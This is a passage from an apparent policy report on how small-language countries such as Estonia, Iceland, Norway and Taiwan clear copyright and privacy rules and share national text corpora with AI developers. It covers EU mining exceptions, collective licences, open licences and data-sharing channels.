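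Recital 106 in the AI Act's preamble, by contrast, implies that providers must comply with EU copyright rules even if they trained their models entirely outside the EU. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, considers this one of the most prominent uncertainties the act has created. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report that would resolve it in favour of rights holders. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026* (2026), Parliament's report calls for EU copyright law to apply wherever the training took place, and for a ban on models that do not comply. The question remains open because the report is not legislation and Szpunar discusses training abroad only in the hypothetical part of his opinion.

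A national institution gains little from this uncertainty. If a library in Tallinn copies books for a company, Estonian law applies because the copying happens in Estonia, no matter where the company later trains its model.

The United States has no specific copyright exception for text and data mining. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, considering its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Verfassungsblog reports that by July 2025 two lower courts had ruled that training might qualify as fair use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from the Westlaw database to train a rival legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training general language models is fair use.

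Japan's law is broader than the EU's. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to use a work for data analysis or for other purposes that do not involve enjoying what it expresses. The article gives copyright owners no opt-out. It also covers more than copying, so a library could in principle pass a training corpus to a developer. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner, as it might if a developer copied a database that its owner sells for analysis.

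*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) estimates that an unrestricted copyright exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, compared with a system in which developers need permission for every work. The present opt-out system would keep €942 billion of this, or 79%. These figures depend on how much growth AI brings and how much a permission system would slow it down, both of which are very uncertain. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published the policy brief, and Meta, which has an interest in the result, funded it.

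Biga argues that transaction costs are an obstacle, because if every rights holder can refuse, a developer may face so many negotiations that nobody uses the text. This is a serious problem for books, whose rights are spread across thousands of authors and heirs, but a much smaller one for Estonian newspapers, because three companies own many of the main titles.

### Estonia's amendment and its publishers' opt-outs

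Estonia's Copyright Act already contains a version of Article 4. Anyone may copy a lawfully accessible work for mining, without permission or payment, unless the author has opted out. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs began work on an amendment, apparently in spring 2025. Its minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the amendment would let AI read all publicly available texts without an opt-out, according to ERR's *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access to public data in Estonian*. She compared how AI "thinks" to how researchers do.

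The proposal seems to add little to copyright law. Liina Kersna, who chaired parliament's cultural affairs committee, told ERR that legal experts had found nothing in current law to stop AI from using public texts. The bigger change would be to data-protection rules, because the ministry wanted to let developers rely on those for scientific research.

At that point, the ministry had produced only a document setting out its intentions, and it was unclear when a bill would reach the government or parliament. The amendment does not appear to have resolved the problem since. In May 2026, *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language*, by Nisu and Vare of the Estonian Language Institute, still described legal uncertainty over copyright and data protection as a frequent obstacle to using language data.

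The amendment would have left opt-outs in place, and publishers were already using them. Public debate had begun that February over whether AI should have free access to Estonian media. Opponents argued that commercial users should ask for permission and pay fair compensation. In the spring, three media groups, Postimees Group, Õhtuleht Kirjastus and Delfi Meedia, asked the National Library to exclude their texts from general data mining. ERR's *Major media houses restrict access to their content in Estonia's Digar archive* reports that these texts can now be lawfully mined in the library only for scientific purposes. This restriction matches the division between Articles 3 and 4.

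Many articles also disappeared from the library's public website, as each publisher set its own limits. *Postimees* is available online only up to 1991, *Õhtuleht* has closed online access to everything from 2000 onwards, and Delfi Meedia has done the same for the last ten years. Publishers cannot stop the library from collecting their work or showing it on authorised computers at five locations in Tallinn and Tartu. The library is also developing a way for people to mine data on other computers.

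A publisher can opt out with a machine-readable notice and keep its archive open, but closing the archive also protects against crawlers that ignore such notices.

The opt-outs could remove a large part of what Estonia can offer companies. Tavast estimates that media texts make up 60% of the national corpus, which would be about 2.3 billion of its 3.8 billion words in 2023. If every media publisher had opted out, 1.5 billion words would have remained for commercial use. If the same share applied to the 8.03 billion words the institute had collected by November 2025, opt-outs could remove about 4.8 billion and leave 3.2 billion.

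These are upper limits, because other organisations, such as the public broadcaster, also publish Estonian media. The directive also does not specify whether an opt-out applies to copies lawfully made before the opt-out. Linguists would lose nothing, since the institute can keep using the texts for research.

The opt-outs mainly affect recent, edited journalism. Since 2017, publishers have had to give the library digital files as well as printed copies, so its text of recent articles doesn't have the recognition errors found in scanned newspapers. Companies that respect the opt-outs will need permission to collect new articles. Experiments covered later measure how much worse a model performs when its developer obeys opt-outs.

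### Personal data in a corpus

Council minutes, court rulings and forum comments name living people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to this personal data even when it is public. The GDPR does not cover dead people, so old books and newspapers usually cause fewer difficulties, although member states can make their own rules to protect dead people's data.

Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground. Consent is one, but an institute cannot ask everyone mentioned in a dataset of billions of words. Public bodies can often rely on a task in the public interest instead. Companies usually rely on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health, religion and political opinions.

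The GDPR relaxes several requirements for scientific research. Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose and store it for longer. They can also refuse to delete a person's data if deletion would seriously impair the research. In return, they have to limit the data to what the research needs and remove or replace names where they can.

The GDPR leaves fairly wide room for using AI in research, but copyright does not, according to a study by Nele Nisu and Aleksei Kelli, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Tartu, reported in Daily Baltic's *EU copyright rules complicate AI development, researchers say* (2026). One likely reason is that the two laws treat research differently. The GDPR's preamble interprets research broadly, including technological development and privately funded research. Article 3 of the copyright directive also depends on who is doing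 the copying, and an ordinary company does not qualify even if its work is scientific.

In its document, the Estonian ministry took the same broad view of research under the GDPR. It is still doubtful whether training a commercial chatbot counts as scientific research, and a data-protection authority could disagree with a company that relied on that view.

Kelli thinks the EU's approach has not been optimal, although nobody planned the tension between the two laws. He says people want to keep their privacy, but tighter rules could let American and Chinese models pull further ahead. He adds that no one but Estonia will digitise Estonian. This is a good argument for letting public institutions build a corpus, but a weaker one for letting companies use it without paying, because a state that values the text could also pay its authors.

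Nisu and Vare propose that the law should distinguish between training a model and using it, with different rules for learning from a text and reproducing it in an answer. For copyright, this resembles Szpunar's approach, which generally permits training but limits what a chatbot can repeat. The distinction is harder to apply to personal data. An institute can delete a name from the next version of its corpus, but not from copies that developers have already downloaded or models they have already trained. Replacing names before release is therefore safer, even though software will miss some.

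## Licences and payment for rights holders

A library needs permission to pass on recent books and newspapers. A state doesn't need permission for text it owns, and can release it under an open licence. For other text, it can ask authors to contribute their work on agreed terms or pay a collecting society for a licence that covers a whole sector. It can also leave publishers to sell to developers directly.

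| Route | Example | Who pays rights holders | What a foreign developer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Text from Norwegian state websites | Nobody | The full text |
| Negotiated contribution | Manuscripts by Icelandic authors | No payment reported | Shuffled fragments |
| Extended collective licence | Norwegian newspapers | The state | A trained model |
| Direct deal | HarperCollins books | The developer | The text, on the contract's terms |

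### Open licences for corpora

An open licence is the simplest option, because the owner gives everyone permission in advance. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs reports that the government chose such licences for everything its language technology programme produced. The licences include CC BY, which requires users to credit the author, and the software licences Apache and MIT. Companies can build the material into commercial products free of charge.

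Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed text, mostly in English, for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which rules out those that forbid commercial use or adaptations. But they accepted licences that require others to share adaptations on the same terms, which the Dutch GPT-NL team rejected.

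A licence on a corpus does not always cover the documents in it. The licences on FineWeb and several other web corpora apply only to the collection, and the copyright in each page stays with its author. Kandpal and colleagues also warn of "license laundering", in which someone who does not own a work republishes it under an open licence, and they left out entire sources because of it. A ministry that releases its own reports knows who owns them, so it can avoid both problems.

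Some licences require credit. Developers can easily name the authors when they pass on a dataset, but nobody has a reliable way to trace a model's answer to the documents behind it. A public body can avoid this problem by choosing CC0, which does not require credit.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on their open text. These did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. But the Llama models were already old by then, and English has far more open text than Icelandic or Estonian. In a small language, open text is largely official documents and old books, so a country that wants recent fiction or journalism in its corpus usually needs an agreement with the rights holders.

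### Iceland's compromise with its writers

Little Icelandic text is available digitally, and only a small fraction of it is literary. The ministry wanted more of it in open corpora, but authors and publishers feared that copying would reduce their sales and that models would imitate their style. The language technology programme therefore negotiated a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland. Authors contribute book manuscripts, and the programme cuts them into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles the fragments and omits the authors' names by default.

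A novel of 80,000 words becomes about 160 fragments. A model trained on these fragments cannot learn their order, so it should not be able to reproduce more than a page or two at a time. Without the authors' names, it also cannot learn from this corpus which style belongs to which author.

This protection is incomplete. Characters' names recur throughout a novel, so someone with the corpus could use them to group the novel's fragments and perhaps put many back in order. A model could also learn to connect an author with a style from reviews and quotations elsewhere, or from a pirated copy of the whole book.

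A model still learns a lot of Icelandic from the fragments, because inflection, vocabulary and idiom mostly depend on the sentence or paragraph. But it loses the connection between distant passages, such as a character who returns after a hundred pages or an argument that takes a whole chapter. At 2.5 tokens a word, a fragment is only about 1,250 tokens long, while current frontier models can process hundreds of thousands at once. Many fragments also begin in the middle of a scene, with a "she" who was introduced earlier in the text.

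If Icelandic books are left out of the training data, a frontier model can still learn from English books how long texts hold together and apply this to Icelandic, but it is less likely to learn how Icelandic novelists do it. The loss would be greater for a model trained mainly on Icelandic.

### Norway's agreement with Kopinor

Kopinor is a collecting society that licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Such a society can normally license only the works of people it represents. Under an extended collective licence, the law extends its agreement to other rights holders in the same field, who can withdraw their works. The Nordic countries have long used these licences where tracing every owner would be impractical. One such licence lets the National Library of Norway show books published up to 2005 to readers in Norway, according to Kopinor. Its terms rule out AI training,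 as Kopinor explains in *Ny Bokhylla-avtale 2024*, so the library had to negotiate again.

The Norwegian government first had the National Library of Norway test whether copyright-protected text improves Norwegian models. Newspaper and book organisations followed the work through regular meetings and could influence it to some extent, Brygfjeld writes in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*. The outcome was the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, which the library and Kopinor signed on 19 December 2025.

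Section 2 limits the licence to newspaper text that is more than a year old. It excludes pictures, audio and video, as well as magazines, weeklies and the specialist press. The National Library of Norway counts the year back from the day it publishes a model, so later models can include later articles. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that the library can for now use text only up to the end of 2024, and notes that the newest content is worth the most.

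Under section 3, the licence covers the rights holders Kopinor represents. It extends to others only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this purpose.

Sections 5 and 6 of the agreement let the library build training corpora and choose which publications to use for each model. Section 11 excludes any training a base model had before the library began working on it. The parties describe generative AI in their introduction as largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works, but the library may still start from a model that a company trained in that way.

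The library may share its finished models with anyone, free of charge, under a licence attached to the agreement (section 7). Section 8 lets Norwegian universities train and share models too, as long as the library has a legal right to give them the text. Section 9 gives the library no right to pass the corpus to other third parties. A company that wants the corpus must first get permission from the rights holders, and the library will then help deliver it.

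Rights holders can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training (section 16). They can also list individual articles for removal, for example because of defamation or privacy, and the library has to act on an updated list every three months. Publishers have a reason to stay, because section 7 exempts those who participate from the licence's ban on competing news services. If so many leave that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library can renegotiate or terminate the agreement under section 19. The state needs this safeguard because the fee does not fall when a publisher withdraws.

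Section 17 of the agreement sets the fee at NOK 45 million for 2026 and links it to consumer prices from 2027. The agreement continues a year at a time, and neither side can give ordinary notice to end it before 1 January 2028 (section 24). Models that the library has already shared stay available after the agreement ends, so schools and companies can build on them without worrying that they will disappear. This also means that publishers can bargain only over future models.

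### Who receives the money

Greger reports that newspapers keep half the money and pass the other half to their journalists. Freelancers and the news agency NTB get separate shares. Within each newspaper, everyone who writes gets an equal amount, whether or not they belong to the union. Those who work only with pictures or video get nothing, because the models train on text. Many journalists can expect NOK 2,000 to 4,000, though some at small newspapers may get up to NOK 10,000 because fewer people share the money. *Aftenposten*, one of the largest newspapers, gets about NOK 450,000, or 1% of the total.

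With equal shares, a journalist's payment does not depend on how much they have written or how useful their writing was to the model. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who heads the journalists' union, told Greger that tailoring payments more closely to each journalist would have required extra staff and cost millions of kroner.

It is hard to tell whether NOK 45 million is a fair price. Pernille Børset, head of legal affairs at MBL, the publishers' association that negotiated the deal, said there was no clear level to go by because nobody had done this before. MBL will review the amount. By Brygfjeld's figures, the payment is slightly more than the NOK 40 million that the 2025 budget initially set aside for organisation and computing power. Digi.no reported in *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* that Kopinor paid out NOK 263 million in September 2026, and the payment made up about a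 sixth of that. Most of the rest came from schools, universities and workplaces that pay to copy books and newspapers.

The scheme does not yet cover books. Kopinor and the library have negotiated an agreement for them, but the government's budget proposal for 2027 funds only the second year of newspaper payments, not the book agreement. Kopinor and organisations of publishers and non-fiction authors argued in *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) that books would add long connected texts, complex reasoning and specialist knowledge. Iceland's fragments lack most of these qualities.

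### A model instead of the text

The library released its first models trained on the licensed newspapers, part of a series called Borealis, on 10 August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. At the launch, the head of Sigma2, which provides the computing power, said pupils in one municipality would be using a chatbot for homework within weeks, as Sigma2 reports in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026).

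Users of the models must accept the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), an adaptation of Apache 2.0. It lets them change the models and sell products based on them, with two main limits. They must not deliberately use a model to recreate its training data. They also must not offer a service whose primary purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers, unless they have an agreement with the copyright holders.

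These limits keep the licence from counting as open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence must not restrict what people use the software for, and this one forbids a particular kind of news service. The library acknowledges that the licence is not open source, but describes it as commercially friendly.

In its *FAQ on the model license* (2026), the library says the second limit is aimed at services that summarise or restate articles so that people no longer need to visit the newspaper. A general chatbot that sometimes answers questions about the news would probably comply, since answering them is not its primary purpose. Users who break the terms get a warning and lose the licence if they do not correct the problem.

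Frontier developers may find it harder to accept that the limits also apply to derivatives. Anyone who passes on a model has to impose them on the next user. A derivative can be a modified version of the library's model or a separate model trained on its output to perform similarly. A company that used Borealis to write Norwegian training text for its next frontier model might therefore have to bind all its customers to the library's terms, under which disputes go to the Oslo District Court. Few companies are likely to agree to these terms for the sake of one language.

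A frontier developer can therefore download a model trained on Norwegian newspapers, but it cannot get the newspapers from the library without the rights holders' permission. The model is of limited use to a company training a much larger one. The company could compare the two models, but it could not simply transfer what the smaller one learned to a model with a different design. Text generated by the smaller model is also a poor substitute for the journalism it was trained on. Iceland, by contrast, offers developers the text itself, broken into pieces.

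### Legal doubts about collective licences

The parties to the Norwegian agreement seem to have been unsure of its legal basis. Under section 20, the library and Kopinor split the cost of claims from outside rights holders equally if the law on extended licences turns out not to cover this use.

Training can require a licence because EU copyright covers even temporary copies. According to Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, the exception for technical copies, such as those a browser makes, probably does not apply to machine learning. If the text and data mining exception applies, as Szpunar thinks, a collecting society that charges for works whose owners have not opted out would be selling a licence the buyer does not need.

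Viveca Still, who advises Finland's finance ministry on legal affairs, questions in *Licensing works for AI* (2026) whether Nordic collecting societies comply with EU law when they license uses that an exception already covers. A 2014 directive requires the societies to negotiate in good faith and charge reasonable fees. She accepts that the scope of the text and data mining exceptions is uncertain, but considers it obvious that nobody needs permission for a use they clearly cover.

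The objection applies less to Norway's agreement, because it lets the library publish the models as well as copy text to train them. Publishing a model could infringe copyright if the model has memorised protected text.

Another concern is that a society representing almost everyone in its field has market power, because buyers have nowhere else to go. Queen Mary University of London's seminar slides *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024) mention a case that Swedish broadcasters brought against the music society Stim over its dominant position, and list complaints about opaque negotiations and poor information for rights holders. The danger is smaller when the buyer is a government, which can change the law if negotiations fail.

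Extended licences are also limited to one country, because the EU's copyright directive lets member states extend a collecting society's licences to non-members only for use on their own territory. Even if Estonia set up such a scheme, it could not license non-members' books for training in an American data centre.

### Denmark, the Netherlands and direct deals

Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI on 8 December 2025, eleven days before Norway's agreement. As Foged explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (2026), the Danish licence covers literary works in AI tools used internally, for example in schools and companies. It would not cover a model like Borealis, which anyone can download.

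Danish authors who want to keep their work out of such tools have to opt out twice, once from the mining exception and once from the collective licence. Others can mine their work for free if they forget the first opt-out, but if they forget only the second, they are entitled to a share of the payment.

DPCMO, which represents Denmark's news publishers, sought talks with OpenAI for several years but failed to reach an agreement. The culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025, but OpenAI refused to take part. A year later, DPCMO announced that it was going to court. This is the publishers' own account, from Rønde (2026), *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*.

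The Dutch arrangement is closer to Norway's, because GPT-NL's agreements with news publishers also let the team train on the text but not pass it on. Sweden and Finland do not appear to have a comparable deal yet, although collecting societies in both countries want developers to pay for licences.

Publishers elsewhere have sold text directly to developers. *AI Licensing* (Copyright Alliance, 2025), a list kept by an American rights holders' group, presents these deals as evidence of a growing market. Prices are seldom public, but one author reported an offer of $2,500 for three years after HarperCollins asked authors in 2024 to license their books to an unnamed AI company (Peters, 2024, *HarperCollins is asking authors to license their books for AI training*). Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft (Roth, 2024, *Microsoft is the mystery AI company licensing HarperCollins books, says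 Bloomberg*).

At that rate, and assuming ten kroner to the dollar, NOK 45 million a year would pay for about 5,400 books, a small part of a national library's collection. A direct deal gives the developer the text itself, but a company has little commercial reason to buy thousands of Estonian novels at this price.

### Consent, lost sales and imitation

For many rights holders, the main issue is consent. In Kopiosto's *A joint statement on AI licensing from the Nordic reproduction rights organisations*, the Nordic societies for text and images declare that creators have the right to decide about every stage of generative AI, from training to the material users put into prompts. Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI* also demands licences for developing any commercial AI model or service.

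One reply is that copyright has never covered every use of a work, and that the EU deliberately chose an exception with an opt-out. Biga, whose work Meta funded, argues that this leaves owners in control without requiring a licence for every work. Paying everyone would also be expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote pretraining data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

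The opt-out argument is weaker for text that developers used before anyone could opt out. Rønde says that Danish publishers could not opt out until at least the summer of 2023, when the mining exception entered Danish law. In a report published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, an expert group says the EU should require explicit consent in advance.

Extended collective licences do not meet that standard either, because they cover non-members until they object. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) refers to a mandate from its member organisations, which is not the same as asking each writer. The advantage of these licences over the mining exception is that rights holders who do nothing still get paid.

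Lost sales are a more practical concern. Biga responds that copyright still applies to a model's output, so an author can take action against a chatbot that reproduces a book. However, the author has to notice the copying first, and copyright does not protect the facts in the book. A travel guide is more at risk than a novel because a chatbot can lawfully give readers much of the information they would have bought the guide for. Norway's licence gives newspapers some extra protection by prohibiting services designed to replace them.

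Authors have less protection against imitation, because copyright covers a work's wording but generally not its style. Leaving authors' names out of the dataset, as Iceland does, makes it harder to get a story in the style of a particular novelist by naming them. But a user can still paste a few pages of a novel into a prompt and ask for more in the same style, even if the model was never trained on that author's work.

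Better national data will make such imitations more convincing, but rights holders can also benefit from better models. Geir Engen of MBL told Greger that publishers made the agreement less for the money than to help models understand Norwegian conditions and draw on reliable information. Still, a government that asks authors for their text is asking them to improve a system that may compete with them, so it has good reason to pay them even where the law does not require it.

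## How national data reaches AI developers

Once the rights to a text are cleared, a developer still has to decide whether the data is worth the trouble of using, and may well decide against it for a language that makes up a thousandth of the training text. Iceland worked directly with one developer, Estonia offered its corpus to all developers, and Taiwan built a public catalogue. European institutions also share data through common channels.

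### Iceland and OpenAI

Iceland began funding language data years before it had a developer to give it to. In 2014 its parliament unanimously passed a resolution on the status of Icelandic in the digital age, and a publicly funded language technology programme followed. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes how a group of universities, companies and institutions built text collections, speech recognition, machine translation and other tools. The state paid the full cost of the core projects and refunded companies half of what they spent on products that used the results. For 2024 to 2026, the programme's steering group proposed funding of at least ISK 200 million a year, roughly $1.5 million.

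In May 2022, Iceland's president and its culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies. They demonstrated the data and offered to help the companies use it. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, the company that now runs the Icelandic leaderboard.

OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, an undated case study, describes the first phase. Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers, who entered prompts into GPT-4 and received four answers to each. They picked the best answer and edited it until it was ideal, and OpenAI trained the model further on the results. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of post-training.

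According to OpenAI, training with human feedback produces results with just 100 examples. Miðeind had earlier trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples and been disappointed. This difference of thousands of times may not be due to human feedback alone, because Miðeind had also moved to a much stronger model, GPT-4. GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic than GPT-3, so a few examples may have been enough to bring out what it had learned in pretraining.

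The case study has no scores from before and after the feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the volunteers achieved. It does include an answer about whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in prams, which still needed correcting after the first round. The answer is sensible and easy to understand, but it uses two feminine adjectives with the masculine noun for "wind" and leaves an accent out of the word for "calmer".

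In the next phase, Iceland supplied text. By September 2024 it had made more than 4 billion words available to OpenAI, along with benchmarks, according to its Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. The ministry says OpenAI used the text to improve GPT-4 Turbo and in all later models up to that date. At 2.5 tokens a word, 4 billion words would be 10 billion tokens, more than twice the Icelandic part of FineWeb2. Some of the words may also come from the web, so the amount new to OpenAI could be much smaller.

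Miðeind also found that OpenAI's models handled rare letters poorly and split Icelandic into too many tokens. The ministry says its exchanges with OpenAI's developers helped to improve later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. OpenAI publishes its tokenisers, so anyone can check the change by counting how many tokens an Icelandic text takes with the old and new ones. The count does not show how much of the improvement is due to Miðeind, because OpenAI had the same reason to help speakers of Hindi and Japanese.

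Neither account mentions a payment, or a commitment by OpenAI to keep using the data. Iceland had little to bargain with, because its open licences already let any company use the programme's results for free. The collaboration gave it the attention of OpenAI's engineers.

Outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI trained on the text. The claim comes from the Icelandic side, while OpenAI's case study covers only the feedback phase. Even if a model could continue a passage from the corpus word for word, it might have learned the passage from another copy. The ministry reports that the GPT models gradually improved on Miðeind's benchmarks with each update. But these updates also improved the models in other ways, so a fairer test would compare Icelandic with a similar language whose speakers had given OpenAI nothing.

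Neither side appears to have published a detailed account of the collaboration since 2024. Sigurbjörnsdóttir (2026), in *ChatGPT trónir á toppnum*, reported in October that ChatGPT is the most popular model among Icelanders who use AI in Icelandic. This is consistent with a successful collaboration but doesn't establish one, because ChatGPT is also popular in countries that never sent OpenAI any text. Iceland is still working on its policy, and a government-appointed group has made recommendations, some of them on language technology, data and copyright (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026).

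### Estonia's offer to Meta

In early 2025 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs announced that it was giving Meta access to the national corpus, then nearly 4 billion words. By that evening the ministry had retitled its press release to say only that Meta was interested, according to ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*. It also told the newspaper *Postimees* that it had not made a separate deal with Meta, so Meta is not known to have promised anything.

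When a radio interviewer asked what Meta would pay for the data, the minister, Liisa Pakosta, said that Estonia wanted Meta to build Estonian into all its applications and that payment was not the point. Arvi Tavast, the director of the Estonian Language Institute, told ERR News that the state had no mechanism for selling the data. His institute and the ministry had spent years trying to persuade Meta to accept the data.

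Tavast thought Estonia had more to gain than Meta. Meta's AI budget for that year was $60 billion, almost three times the Estonian state budget, so Estonia could never pay for such work itself. He also considered Meta a good partner because Estonians could use its open models in return for their data. This argument depends on Meta continuing to release its models, which Estonia cannot require without a deal.

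Tavast said that the conditions were the same for everyone, so Meta had no privileged position. Pakosta said that she would meet the Chinese company DeepSeek if it asked, but that Estonia took a different view of countries that did not share its values and legal framework. These positions are hard to combine, because once anyone can download a corpus, the government cannot keep it from developers in particular countries.

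ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free* reports that other members of the government objected. Prime Minister Kristen Michal, who had just met newspaper editors, said the state should not hand over media archives to the first company that asked. Heidy Purga, the culture minister, called Estonia's databases worth their weight in gold and complained that Meta did business in the country without paying taxes. But she agreed that Estonia needed to be able to train its own models.

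Kristina Kallas, the education minister, supported giving developers access once the state had resolved the copyright and privacy problems. Her ministry planned to bring AI into schools that autumn and needed it to work in Estonian. She also wanted developers to have university theses, which she said were not available to them.

The dispute was partly about what Estonia was offering. Andres Jõesaar, the culture ministry's media adviser, was willing to consider sharing a corpus of words, but not articles, books and films. He compared the idea of sharing those works to Donald Trump's demand for Ukraine's minerals. Pakosta also distinguished the corpus from media content, although she said discussions were also under way about the archive of ERR, the public broadcaster.

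The distinction is fairly weak. A language model learns from running text, so a list of words would be of little use to Meta, and most of the corpus is media content. Tavast explained that any copyright or privacy restriction on a text still applies when the text is part of the corpus. His institute coordinates the collection but does not own it. It was therefore unclear how many of the nearly 4 billion words Meta could lawfully use, and the publishers' opt-outs that spring reduced the number.

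By November 2025, Aedmaa and Uiboaed listed two global AI companies, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, among the institute's partners. This suggests that contact with Meta continued, but not that either company trained on the corpus, and neither appears to have said it did. The training-data summaries required by the EU's AI Act could confirm this if they named the corpus. Testing the companies' models would not confirm it, because large developers probably have plenty of other Estonian text.

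### Taiwan's public catalogue

Mandarin, the main language of Taiwan, is widely spoken, but Taiwan's government is concerned that models learn mostly from English and from Chinese in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and learn little about Taiwan's own usage and culture. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) therefore opened a catalogue of government text in December 2025. According to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!*, it started with 600 million tokens in more than 2,000 datasets from over 200 agencies.

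At the end of August 2026 the catalogue had just over 2 billion tokens, as reported in SETN's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容*. By 5 December it had 6.5 billion in more than 8,000 datasets, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). About three-quarters of the year's growth came in those last three months.

The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion tokens, more than half of the total, including research on water quality and climate. A competition that MODA announced in July may be one reason for such large uploads. Its rules, set out in MODA's *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), rank contributors only by the number of tokens they had published by 31 October. The environment ministry came first among central agencies.

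Token count is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, supplied 6.2 million tokens of research and popular science, according to MODA. CNA's *數發部偕客委會新增客語語料 充實本土AI訓練基礎* (2026) reports that the government's Hakka council added about 20 million tokens in July, including publications and historical archives. The Hakka council's tokens make up only 0.3% of the catalogue, but Hakka is a minority language with much less text online than Mandarin, so they could be more useful to a model than another 20 million tokens about water quality.

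Agencies can choose between two licences, which MODA's *建構「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」地方政府語料徵集研商會議* (2026) compares. The first is Taiwan's ordinary open data licence. It is irrevocable and lets anyone use the text for any purpose, as long as they credit the agency. The second, which MODA wrote for this catalogue, permits only AI training. It has several conditions:

- Developers must name the dataset, its provider and the year, but need not credit each item in it.
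- They must label the model's output as AI-generated.
- The model's output must not closely resemble the original text or damage its market.
- They must not use the text for illegal or unethical purposes.

Taiwan's training licence does not apply to the finished model, so a developer can release or sell the model on its own terms. Anyone who builds on Norway's Borealis models, by contrast, has to pass on the National Library of Norway's restrictions. Frontier developers will probably find Taiwan's terms much easier to accept, although the ban on harming the market for the original text is vague.

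Foreign companies can apply too, under MODA's *臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫申請須知及使用規範* (2025). Applicants describe their project, the model, the computing power they expect to use and the kinds of text they need, and attach supporting documents. MODA aims to decide within seven working days. It gives priority to applicants who have contributed text themselves and to companies it has selected for a state computing programme.

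Users agree not to try to identify people in the data. If they find personal information, they must report it and delete their copy. MODA can ask users for progress reports and can withdraw access from anyone who misuses the text. Users who lose access must also stop using what they have downloaded, but the rules do not require them to withdraw a model they have already trained.

MODA learns more about its users through these procedures than Iceland or Estonia can from an open download. By the end of August, 59 people or organisations had applied, including the computer maker ASUS. But MODA depends on users to report what they did with the text, and a developer can get the openly licensed part from the government's open data site without applying.

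The known users work on a small scale. MODA provides a sample application for training a model of Taiwanese, another of the island's languages, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single graphics card. At an event in December, three groups presented what they had built with the catalogue: a small language model, a customer-service assistant for finance, and Chinese models for fields such as law and cybersecurity. None of the groups is a frontier developer, though MODA says it also wants to work with foreign AI teams.

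### European channels

The Common European Language Data Space is a marketplace for text, recordings and other language data. The EU gave it €6 million for three years, with an option of €2 million for a fourth. Vasiļjevs (2025), in *Country Workshop Estonia*, explains how it works. An organisation installs a program called a connector, describes its dataset and attaches a licence, which is compulsory. Every participant can then see the offer in a shared catalogue. A buyer negotiates through its own connector, and the data goes directly from provider to buyer, so no central body has to store it.

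This could suit a publisher that wants to be paid and to decide who gets its archive. The buyer must accept the licence and any further conditions the provider sets. A monitoring service logs the transactions, recording who obtained a dataset but not which models the buyer trained on it.

The organisers do not check the quality of the data. They argue that no general measure of quality is possible, because a dataset can be very useful for one purpose and useless for another. Providers are supposed to describe their data well enough for buyers to judge it. A careful developer would still have to test each dataset.

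In June 2025 the marketplace was at an early stage, with 15 connectors in testing and 190 organisations in its user group. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, helps run it. Vasiļjevs, who works for Tilde, considers the shortage of data by far the biggest obstacle to European language models, and he expects publishers, libraries, broadcasters and companies to supply new text. A frontier developer has little reason to install special software until they do so on a large scale.

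HPLT requires much less effort from developers, who can download its web corpora. Aedmaa and Uiboaed report that the Estonian Language Institute also works through HPLT with OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project developing language models for Europe. This way, the institute can reach several users without negotiating with each of them.

Whatever HPLT publishes is also available to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They only have to follow the licence, and they need not tell anyone they used the data. Publishing data this way is reasonable for a country that mainly wants as many models as possible to learn its language. It would not suit text whose owners want payment or a say in who uses it.

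### What a developer needs before it will use a dataset

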